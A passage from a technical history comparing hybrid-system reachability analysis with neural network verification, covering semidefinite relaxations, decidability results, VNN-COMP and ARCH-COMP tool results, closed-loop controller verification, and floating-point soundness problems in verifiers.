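The comparison weakens because network verifiers have far fewer steps in which to lose precision. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, and the image classifiers in the competition have around twenty, whereas a flowpipe can need tens of thousands of time steps or more, as it did for Robertson's reaction. However, each layer can involve thousands of uncertain units.

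### Semidefinite relaxations stayed small

Sum-of-squares methods also have a counterpart for neural networks. In 2018 Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang described ReLUs by quadratic conditions and relaxed these to a semidefinite program. The output a equals max(0, x) exactly when a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a(a − x) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite.

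For |x| = a + b, with b = max(0, −x), this relaxation is exact. The proof that the sum is at most 1 is the identity

1 − (a + b) = (1 − x²)/2 + (1 − a − b)²/2 + (x − a + b)²/2 − a(a − x) − b(b + x).

The last two terms are zero for the real network, and the other terms cannot be negative when x is between −1 and 1. The method can be tighter than linear bounds on larger networks because it also relates the neurons in a layer to each other, whereas CROWN bounds each ReLU separately.

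The matrix makes this harder to compute than linear bounds, which need only two lines for each neuron. The matrix has one row for each input and each neuron, plus one for the constant. For an ACAS Xu network that is 306 rows. An ordinary solver can manage that once, but branch and bound would have to solve it again for every case, and Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits on a single property. One of the smaller image networks in the 2026 competition has 3,072 inputs and 1,750 ReLUs. Its matrix would have 4,823 rows and more than 11 million independent entries, nearly as many as the matrix for a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables.

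In 2025 Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues revived the idea without the large matrix. Their method, SDP-CROWN, uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a linear bound that accounts for how neurons vary together, then applies it within ordinary bound propagation. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues' paper mentions semidefinite programming.

### Decidable but expensive

Undecidability led hybrid-system researchers to use approximation, but it cannot explain the same move for ReLU networks, which have an exact verification procedure. Bollig (2026) gives a particularly direct proof that such a procedure exists in *Verification of Neural Networks*, by writing real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and building an automaton that reads the strings and checks the network's sums digit by digit.

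The difficulty is computation time. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning logical formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore check whether an assignment satisfies every clause of a formula. Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. In the paper's appendix, 0.5 also satisfies the printed condition, but the result still holds because the condition can be replaced by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero. For x from 0 to 1, this happens only when x is 0 or 1.

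CVC4 and Z3 can decide such questions in principle, but neither answered any of the eight simple ones within four hours. The amount of computation also mattered for hybrid systems, where HyTech's polyhedra grew exponentially in the worst case, but researchers there faced undecidability as well.

A feedforward network more closely resembles a hybrid system with a bounded number of steps, since data pass through each layer once. Loops remove this bound and bring back the harder problem. Bollig also covers recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in, and for these it is undecidable whether the network accepts at least one input sequence. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result for some temporal properties of systems controlled by a ReLU network.

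The sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are smooth activation functions that contain exponentials. In the 1950s Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The question was still open when Isac and colleagues showed that such an algorithm would also decide whether a sigmoid or tanh network satisfies a given property, because each y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ.

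They also proved the converse, but only for networks that may also use the function ln(max(0, x) + 1). This function lets them express the logarithm, because between 0 and 1, ln x equals ln(x + 1) plus the inverse of the sigmoid minus twice the inverse of tanh. With logarithms they can express products, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and so encode Tarski's problem as a question about networks. They left the converse open for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Questions about those networks may therefore be easier to decide than Tarski's full problem.

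Allowing a small error removes the uncertainty, as it did for dReal. According to earlier work cited by Isac and colleagues, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoids as well as ReLUs if the answer may be wrong by a small ε in the output. Gao and colleagues had found the same complexity for δ-weakened formulas with exponentials. So the parallel with hybrid systems is quite close for smooth networks, while for ReLU networks it holds for the methods but only partly for the reasons behind them.

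### What the change gained

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers, mostly in versions from around 2022, on whether an image classifier's label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.012. The table shows how many of 2,500 such questions six of the tools answered for ReLU networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The time limit was one hour per question. Marabou is the successor of Reluplex and, like Reluplex, has a simplex core.

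| Tool | Method | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | simplex with case splits | one CPU core | 1,001 | 400 |
| VeriNet | symbolic intervals with splitting | one CPU core | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | star sets, a relative of zonotopes | one CPU core | 1,754 | 76 |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | linear bounds with splitting | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
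| BaDNB | dual bounds with splitting | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

The MNIST results are more informative about proofs. Of the 2,308 MNIST questions that at least one GPU tool answered, 2,180 were answered with proofs, while 2,262 of the 2,364 answered CIFAR-10 questions were answered with counterexamples. On MNIST, VeriNet answered nearly 1.8 times as many questions as Marabou on the same kind of processor core, so its method brought gains even without a GPU. BaDNB answered fewer MNIST questions than VeriNet despite using a GPU. Marabou still answered 20 MNIST questions that none of the other four CPU tools could.

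GPUs suit bound propagation because most of the work is multiplying large matrices, and a tool can process many cases in one batch. The steps of a simplex search mostly have to run one after another, and so do the time steps of a flowpipe. Within each time step, a nonlinear model with seven variables leaves little to compute in parallel. This may be one reason GPUs have changed network verification more than they have changed reachability analysis.

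The problems also differ in size. The nonlinear hybrid benchmarks of 2026 have at most 15 variables that follow differential equations, although the linear heat benchmark reaches 125,000. In VNN-COMP 2026, the number of inputs ranges from 1 to more than a million. The largest standard image classifier, VGG-16, has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. But the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty, because many questions allow only tiny changes to one image and leave most ReLUs with a fixed sign.

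ACAS Xu allows a rough comparison over time. In 2017 Reluplex took about ten days to solve 166 cases, and timed out on five others. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per case for 186 cases, or six hours in total. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the new tool Vibecheck solved all of them. The machines were newer and had GPUs, but nnenum, running on 64 virtual CPU cores, also proved all 139 properties that hold.

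Linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs is the leading approach in 2026. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the regular track, where it solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Vibecheck, which combines linear bounds with zonotopes, star sets and exact optimization, came second with 2,279 points. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 1,814 points.

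Exact methods have survived mainly as parts of these tools. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds to narrow the search, then runs an exact optimizer. NeuralSAT keeps the logical search of an SMT solver, which learns from failed cases, but uses numerical bounds to rule cases out. NeuralSAT placed second in the 2025 competition, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and fourth a year later. Marabou entered neither contest, but research on the simplex approach continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

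The exponential number of cases still limits the leading method. One 2026 benchmark consists of 60 questions about image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen chose the questions to cover a range of difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

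## 2019–2026: verifying neural network controllers with tools from both fields

Most VNN-COMP questions concern a single pass through a network. A network that steers a vehicle runs many times a second, and each output changes the vehicle state that the network receives next. Closed-loop verification means proving that the vehicle stays safe throughout. It requires bounds on the network's output, which network verifiers compute, and enclosures of the solutions of differential equations, which flowpipe tools compute. If the two fields are converging, we should therefore see it in work on this problem.

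Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. The controller is usually digital, so it reads the plant's state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between.

### Why separate bounds fail

Suppose the plant is x' = u, and every half unit of time a network sets u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which equals −x. Since u stays constant between updates, x becomes x + 0.5u = 0.5x after each period. If x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 after one period.

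Now suppose a network verifier bounds u and passes the result to a flowpipe tool. Even a perfect verifier can report only that u lies between −1.1 and −0.9. The flowpipe tool has to combine every x with every u:

[0.9, 1.1] + 0.5 · [−1.1, −0.9] = [0.35, 0.65]

The computed range has grown from 0.2 to 0.3 wide, while the true range has shrunk to 0.1. After ten periods, the computed range is about 11.5 wide and the true range about 0.0002. Both tools worked correctly, but the computed range grows because the interval for u does not capture that a high x comes with a strongly negative u.

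Describing both quantities with the same variable fixes this. If x = 1 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, then u = −1 − 0.1α and x + 0.5u = 0.5 + 0.05α, which gives the exact range. This is easy here because everything is linear. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the relation between x and u they can preserve through a nonlinear network and a nonlinear plant.

### Verisig: a network as a hybrid system

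*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) avoided joining tools from the two fields by turning the network itself into a hybrid system. This works because the sigmoid function σ solves a simple differential equation. For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at 0.5, obeys g' = x·g·(1 − g) and equals σ(x) at t = 1. To compute σ(2), for example, a flowpipe tool can follow g' = 2g(1 − g) from 0.5 for one unit of time, reaching about 0.88.

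Each layer becomes a mode that lasts for one unit of artificial time. The jump to the next mode applies the layer's weights and resets every g to 0.5. A network with N neurons per layer needs 2N variables, one for each neuron's input and one for its g. The network and the plant together form a single hybrid system that existing tools can analyse. Ivanov and colleagues considered dReach, but it scaled less well in their trials than Flow*, which could handle a few hundred variables.

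They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They used Verisig and Flow* to prove that the car reaches its goal with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof took about three hours in total, because the controller behaves so differently across this range that they had to divide it into 12 pieces. The proof failed for positions between −0.60 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.60 then scored only 88.

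The translation adds many variables, even though a network verifier could bound the network directly. Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with a piecewise-linear encoding solved by Gurobi, using networks without a plant. Gurobi was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### Star sets and polynomial zonotopes

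Other researchers extended the set representations used in reachability analysis to neural networks. A star set, like a zonotope, is a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, but its coefficients can be constrained by any linear inequalities, whereas a zonotope's must lie between −1 and 1. When a guard cuts a square along its diagonal, no zonotope can represent the remaining triangle exactly, but a star set can with one extra inequality. A ReLU cuts sets in the same way, so star sets can represent each of its two cases exactly.

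Researchers first used star sets to verify large linear systems. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied them in *NNV* to neural networks and to the closed loop. Because the plant's state and the control input share the same coefficients, the method preserves the relation between them through each control period. An earlier method based on polyhedra lost this relation, and its sets grew rapidly.

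Star sets also worked well on networks alone. Tran and colleagues checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds, and exact star sets took 1,371. Approximate star sets took 52 seconds but left 16 networks undecided, while zonotopes took 3 seconds and left 43 undecided. The network verifier nnenum also uses star sets.

For nonlinear plants, NNV calls CORA. CORA's developers later built their own method for networks. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes this method. A polynomial zonotope can include products and powers of its coefficients. For example, it can represent the curve of points (α, α²), which an ordinary zonotope would have to enclose in a larger convex set.

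A single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1 shows the advantage. The narrowest band between two parallel lines that contains max(0, x) has a height of 0.5. The curve (x + 1)²/4 is never below max(0, x) and at most 0.25 above it, so a curved band needs only half the height. CORA passes the set through such curves layer by layer and adds the error of each approximation. It then combines the network's outputs with the plant's states, using the same coefficients for both. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) also preserves linear or polynomial relations between the parts of the loop.

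Kochdumper and colleagues reported that CORA took 3 seconds on a unicycle model with a 500-neuron controller, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock, a tool that approximates the whole network by a polynomial fitted to samples. They took the other tools' times from earlier papers, so the times come from different computers. They attributed JuliaReach's slower time mainly to the relations it loses when it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope.

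### CROWN bounds inside a flowpipe

Taylor models also preserve relations, but they are hard to propagate through a network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that linear Taylor models become too loose because they approximate each layer without considering later layers, while higher-order models require too much computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, and its bounds are often much tighter.

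The paper therefore uses CROWN for the network and converts its result back into a Taylor model. Since a Taylor model has only one polynomial, the lower and upper lines must have the same slope. For a ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, the lines x/2 and x/2 + 0.5 bound the output and have the same slope. The output becomes x/2 plus a remainder between 0 and 0.5, so the plant calculation can continue with the x/2 term instead of a plain interval.

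CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, similarly connects the two fields, using existing software from each. It computes linear bounds on the network's output with the team's library, follows the plant with Taylor models in Flow*, and combines the two symbolically. It also splits the starting set into smaller boxes and processes them in parallel.

### From three tools to four

ARCH-COMP introduced a category for neural network controllers in 2019. The category's first report, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), covers three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. Its *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. None of the original three tools took part in 2026, though NNV still took part in 2025, according to the category's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

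| Tool | Method for the network | Method for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig (2019) | differential equations | Flow* |
| NNV (2019 and 2025) | star sets | star sets or CORA |
| CORA (2026) | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | CROWN bounds | Flow* |
| immrax (2026) | CROWN bounds | intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach (2026) | zonotopes | Taylor models |

Verisig used a hybrid-system tool for both the network and the plant. By 2026, two of the four entrants used CROWN, a method from neural network verification, for the network, but all four still used reachability methods for the plant.

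Some researchers work in both fields. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, with NNV fifth and CORA sixth. Stanley Bak, who co-wrote the papers on NNV and on CORA's polynomial zonotopes, was on the teams behind Vibecheck, which came second, and nnenum, which came eleventh. CORA's method also differs between contests, and for networks alone it uses ordinary zonotopes, which it can process in large batches on a GPU.

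### Results on the 2026 benchmarks

The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe. "Unknown" means the tool could not decide, and a dash means the report lists no result. The immrax column is for a modified model in which the network reacts continuously instead of holding its output between readings.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
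|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

No tool was best overall. In the double pendulum problem, a network adjusts the forces on two linked arms every 0.05 seconds, and the task is to show that both angles and both angular velocities stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 225 boxes and JuliaReach into 72, while CORA could not decide the problem.

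The order reversed on the quadrotor. The model has 12 variables, and the controller has to bring the aircraft to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CORA took about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, or one part in 10¹² of the original volume.

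In the navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The two controllers have the same structure, but the developers trained one with whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes to verify that controller, compared with 640 for the other. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other, a larger effect than the choice of tool had.

All these controllers are small by the standards of VNN-COMP, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They are difficult to verify because the analysis must be repeated at every control step. In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a tool has to combine its analyses of the network and the plant 500 times. Only CORA proved the property, after reducing each range of starting values to 40% of its length.

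Nobody has solved the original spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. Precision seems at least as important, because the fastest permitted starting state at the nearest corner is already within 2% of the speed limit. JuliaReach solved a version with half the range of starting velocities in seven seconds.

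### Stability certificates for neural controllers

Flowpipes usually cover a limited time. To show that a controller eventually brings the plant to a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For x' = −x, the function x² from the earlier safety proof also works, since its rate of change is −2x².

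A program can train the controller together with a network that serves as V. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier has to check them everywhere else. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used dReal, which Gao had helped develop, to do this.

Verification is difficult near the target state. To verify V = x², dReal searches for a state where −2x² ≥ 0. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition is −2x² ≥ −0.001, which holds whenever x is within about 0.022 of the target, x = 0. The solver may therefore report a possible violation even though V is correct. If the user excludes states within 0.03 of the target, the solver has to confirm the decrease everywhere else. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the target, but not what it does after that.

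Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used α,β-CROWN instead. They wrote the controller, the plant and V as one computation, so the linear bounds preserve the relations between them. The verifier accepts a box of states if V decreases as required throughout the box, or if the box lies entirely outside the region V < ρ. Otherwise it splits the box. Near the target, the decrease approaches zero and only very tight bounds can confirm it, so they changed the splitting rule to favour splits there. They then searched for the largest ρ that the verifier could prove, so that the guarantee would cover more starting states.

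They say they could solve harder problems than earlier verifiers, including the one Chang and colleagues used, mainly because they propagated bounds efficiently on GPUs. This is plausible because linear bounds preserve relations between variables that interval arithmetic loses. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies the same idea to reachability by bounding one complete step of the loop at a time. For the example at the start of this section, CROWN would simplify x + 0.5u to 0.5x and get the exact range.

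Checking such certificates is now a standard problem in network verification. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 questions about a Lyapunov function V for a two-dimensional quadrotor with six inputs, and the time limit averaged about 27 seconds. Each question covers a ring of states c₁ < V < c₂, which excludes the difficult area around the target. Another benchmark covers safety certificates, similar to barrier certificates, for control tasks with two to six state variables.

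### From a theorem to a network specification

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connect the two fields by deriving a condition on the network from a proof in differential dynamic logic (dL) and then giving that condition to a network verifier.

The braking car from the section on theorem proving is an example. With brakes of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the theorem allows coasting at speed v only if the stop line is at least v²/10 + v/2 metres away. Suppose a network chooses between coasting and braking. If it brakes in every state where the line is closer than that, the theorem applies to the network too. Checking this means analysing a single pass through the network, without a differential equation or flowpipe, and the result covers any number of decisions.

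The condition contains v², but network verifiers traditionally accept only linear conditions. One solution is to prove slightly more than the theorem needs. For speeds from 0 to 20, the line 2.5v is never below the curve, so it is enough to prove that the network brakes whenever the stop line is closer than 2.5v metres. At 10 metres per second, the network must then brake within 25 metres of the stop line instead of 15, so a safe network could fail the test. Splitting the speeds at 10 and using a separate line for each half reduces the largest excess from 10 metres to 2.5. HyTech's users tightened their constant bands in the same way.

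The network competition has begun to accept such conditions directly. Its new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports nonlinear expressions, and its 2026 extended track included 50 questions in a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) continues the theorem-proving work.

This approach needs a person to find the theorem first, which took experts considerable effort for ACAS X. But the two tools then exchange only one formula, once instead of at every control step.

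### Whether soundness survives the joins

A combined proof can be wrong even if each tool is sound, because the tools may analyse slightly different systems. The change that immrax makes is the clearest example. For the plant x' = u with u = −x, continuous control brings x towards zero. If the controller reads x only every 2.5 time units and holds u constant in between, each period multiplies x by −1.5, so the system is unstable. A proof for the continuous version therefore may not hold for the digital one.

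In the 2026 competition, this difference changed a verdict. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a single pendulum meets its specification, while immrax found a violation in its own version of the model. For a problem about controlling the orientation of a rigid body, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but according to the text, immrax verified the property. The problem description also gives the goal as showing that the specification does not hold, although the other three tools proved that it does.

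The proofs for the VerticalCAS benchmark, which is based on ACAS X, also cover only part of the problem. A pilot who receives an advisory can often choose among three accelerations, and the property should hold for every choice. Over ten steps there can be up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices. The three tools that attempted the benchmark followed one fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration, so their proofs apply only to pilots who follow that rule. The hybrid-game proofs about ACAS X, by contrast, account for each aircraft's choices. The benchmark description also gives climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, presumably an error for feet per minute. Sasaki and colleagues note that the specifications are still plain text and suggest a standard format.

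Replacing the plant with a neural network can cause a larger gap. The Lyapunov benchmark at VNN-COMP models the quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate its real dynamics. More tools can then handle the problem, but a proof applies only to this model unless someone also bounds its error. Ivanov and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 when explaining why they did not approximate the plant with a network.

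Rounding errors in one tool can also affect the other's results. Flow* rounds its intervals outwards, but α,β-CROWN uses ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. If CROWN's upper bound on a control output is too low by 10⁻⁷, Flow* will enclose the solutions for a set of outputs that may not include the true one. The 2026 description of CROWN-Reach mentions no extra margin for this. An error of that size would rarely change a verdict on these benchmarks, but the combined result lacks the numerical soundness that Flow* provides on its own.

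In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never gave conflicting answers on a problem that more than one of them decided. They bound the network in different ways and use separate software for the plant, although CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both rely on Taylor models there. Their agreement therefore makes it less likely that any of them has a gross error where the network and plant analyses join, at least on these 12 benchmarks. Agreement would not reveal a mistake in the shared problem description or a rounding error too small to affect the answer.

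## 2021–2026: numerical errors and proof checking in neural network verification

Most network verifiers compute their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In 2021 two groups showed that rounding errors could lead verifiers to certify false properties. Researchers have since built tests that expose such errors, and verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check. They have also found that a correct proof about a network's formula may not apply to the network as it runs, a problem that better arithmetic in the verifier cannot solve.

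### Attacks on exact verifiers

A verifier certifies an image as robust if it proves that no small change to the image can alter the label. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found cases in which a verifier certified an image, but the network, when run, gave a nearby image a different label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the network compute at different precisions.

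Dániel Zombori and colleagues instead exploited errors inside the verifier. They targeted solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear inequalities with yes-or-no choices, such as whether a ReLU is active. These solvers use heuristics that can make them unsound. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it succeeded against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimization. It failed against β-CROWN and three other tools that rely on bound propagation.

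Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they must decide close cases. Suppose the correct label's score beats every other score by at least 10⁻⁹ for all permitted images. A complete verifier must return "holds", but if the network's rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷, the network may still output a different label when it runs. A verifier with looser bounds would probably have returned "unknown".

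A solver also failed in 2024 without any attacker. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an error in Marabou on a benchmark of small vision transformers, which are image classifiers with more complicated layers. Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the remaining problem to the optimizer Gurobi. Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed where the team expected one. The competing α,β-CROWN team discovered the error.

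### Hidden counterexamples

A false "holds" is hard to detect on most benchmarks, because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult question unless some tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore created SoundnessBench and planted counterexamples in some of its questions, choosing ones that the usual search methods would have trouble finding.

VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 SoundnessBench questions about two image-sized networks. The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues give.

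| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

CORA found none of the planted counterexamples, but it made no false claims. It answered only the 14 questions it could prove and left the other 46 open, as a sound verifier should when its search fails. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers out of 35. The competition counts both false "holds" answers and invalid or missing counterexamples as wrong, so some of the eight may be failed counterexamples.

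α,β-CROWN answered all 60 questions and got one wrong. That was its only wrong answer among the 3,373 questions of the regular track, and it occurred on its own team's benchmark.

### A correct proof about a different network

Verifiers analyze a formula with real numbers, but the program that a computer runs rounds its results. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. The 64-bit floating-point format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only every second one just above that, so 2⁵³ + 1 can round to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0, while computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right gives 1.

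Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding and evaluates a sum in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. It gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the formula. But a network that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision outputs 0, so the bound excludes the actual output even though the verifier is numerically sound. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have enclosed 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and obtained [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

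Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact outputs of the network's mathematical formula, and practically sound if they cover every output the running network can produce. They prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or can vary. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find the worst case, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Using exact fractions in the verifier doesn't help either, because the running network rounds its results and exact fractions don't account for that rounding.

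In practice the order of the additions is often unknown. A neuron may add hundreds or thousands of products, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on specially designed digit classifiers. One of these networks classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when a GPU processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Every verifier, including some whose developers had carefully accounted for floating-point errors, detected the problem in the easiest network but wrongly certified at least two others. One of the networks that every verifier wrongly certified behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so its failure is possible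 but was not observed.

These networks were meant to expose the gap, so the results do not show how often it matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides some evidence from a search for errors in the results of a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. On three normally trained image classifiers, the search found false certificates, but only for image changes of size 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶. At the standard sizes for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, it did not refute any test image's certificate.

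When an attacker could alter the weights, however, the search refuted certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified digits and for 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 photographs, although each altered network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Deployed soundness therefore matters most to someone who receives a network from a source they don't trust. Someone who trained the network is less exposed, but they still can't learn how large the rounding errors are from a proof about the formula.

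Hybrid-system verifiers largely avoid this problem. Physical quantities such as a car's position or a chemical concentration are not rounded, so real-valued equations are a natural description of the plant. A numerically sound flowpipe covers the plant's behavior to the extent that the model is accurate. Rounding enters only through the digital controller, and Roux's separate calculation can show that the controller's errors fit within the slack of an invariant. A neural network verifier, however, must check a program that rounds, and the real-valued formula only approximates that program.

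### How VNN-COMP scores an answer

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Timeouts and "unknown" answers score zero. A tool that answers "violated" must supply an input for the organisers to run, but one that answers "holds" needs no proof. A "holds" answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A guess of "holds" therefore raises a tool's expected score if the chance that someone refutes it is below one in 16. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches around the most extreme ones and can answer "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it received credit for 204 of them, including 59 on one benchmark where it tied with α,β-CROWN for full marks, and it gave only two wrong answers.

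The penalty also has a limit. Once a tool's point total on a benchmark falls below zero, it scores zero there, and further mistakes do not lower its score. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers, and ended with −3,270 points, which the competition converted to a score of 0 out of 100.

The penalties changed the ranking. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" instead of wrong results on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, it would have scored about 1,866 in total and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

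The scoring catches a wrong "holds" answer only if someone finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may be right about all 200, but it finished tenth overall and proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Marabou's error came to light on the same benchmark in 2024.

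Scores on each benchmark are relative to the best tool's score, so ACT's unchecked answers lowered the other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN finished 56 points short of the maximum of 2,400. It lost 38.5 of these points on the transformer benchmark and 17 on SoundnessBench.

The SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU benchmarks come with known answers, which could serve as an independent check. The organisers list this as an idea to explore.

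### When a tolerance makes a correct proof wrong

The organisers also have to decide when a counterexample is valid. They run the submitted input through the network, but the result depends on rounding. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They had not noticed this in earlier competitions, and it happened on ordinary benchmarks with no attacker.

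Earlier competitions had dealt with rounding by allowing a small tolerance. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.0000005. It cannot, because y is at most 1. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a tool could submit x = 1.0000005 as a counterexample, and the organisers would accept it even though it lies just outside the permitted range. A tool that had correctly proved the property could then lose 150 points.

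The tolerance acted as a δ-weakening, as in dReal, so the verdicts "holds" for the original problem and "violated" for the relaxed one could both be correct. The competition was wrong to treat a solution of the relaxed problem as refuting a proof about the original one.

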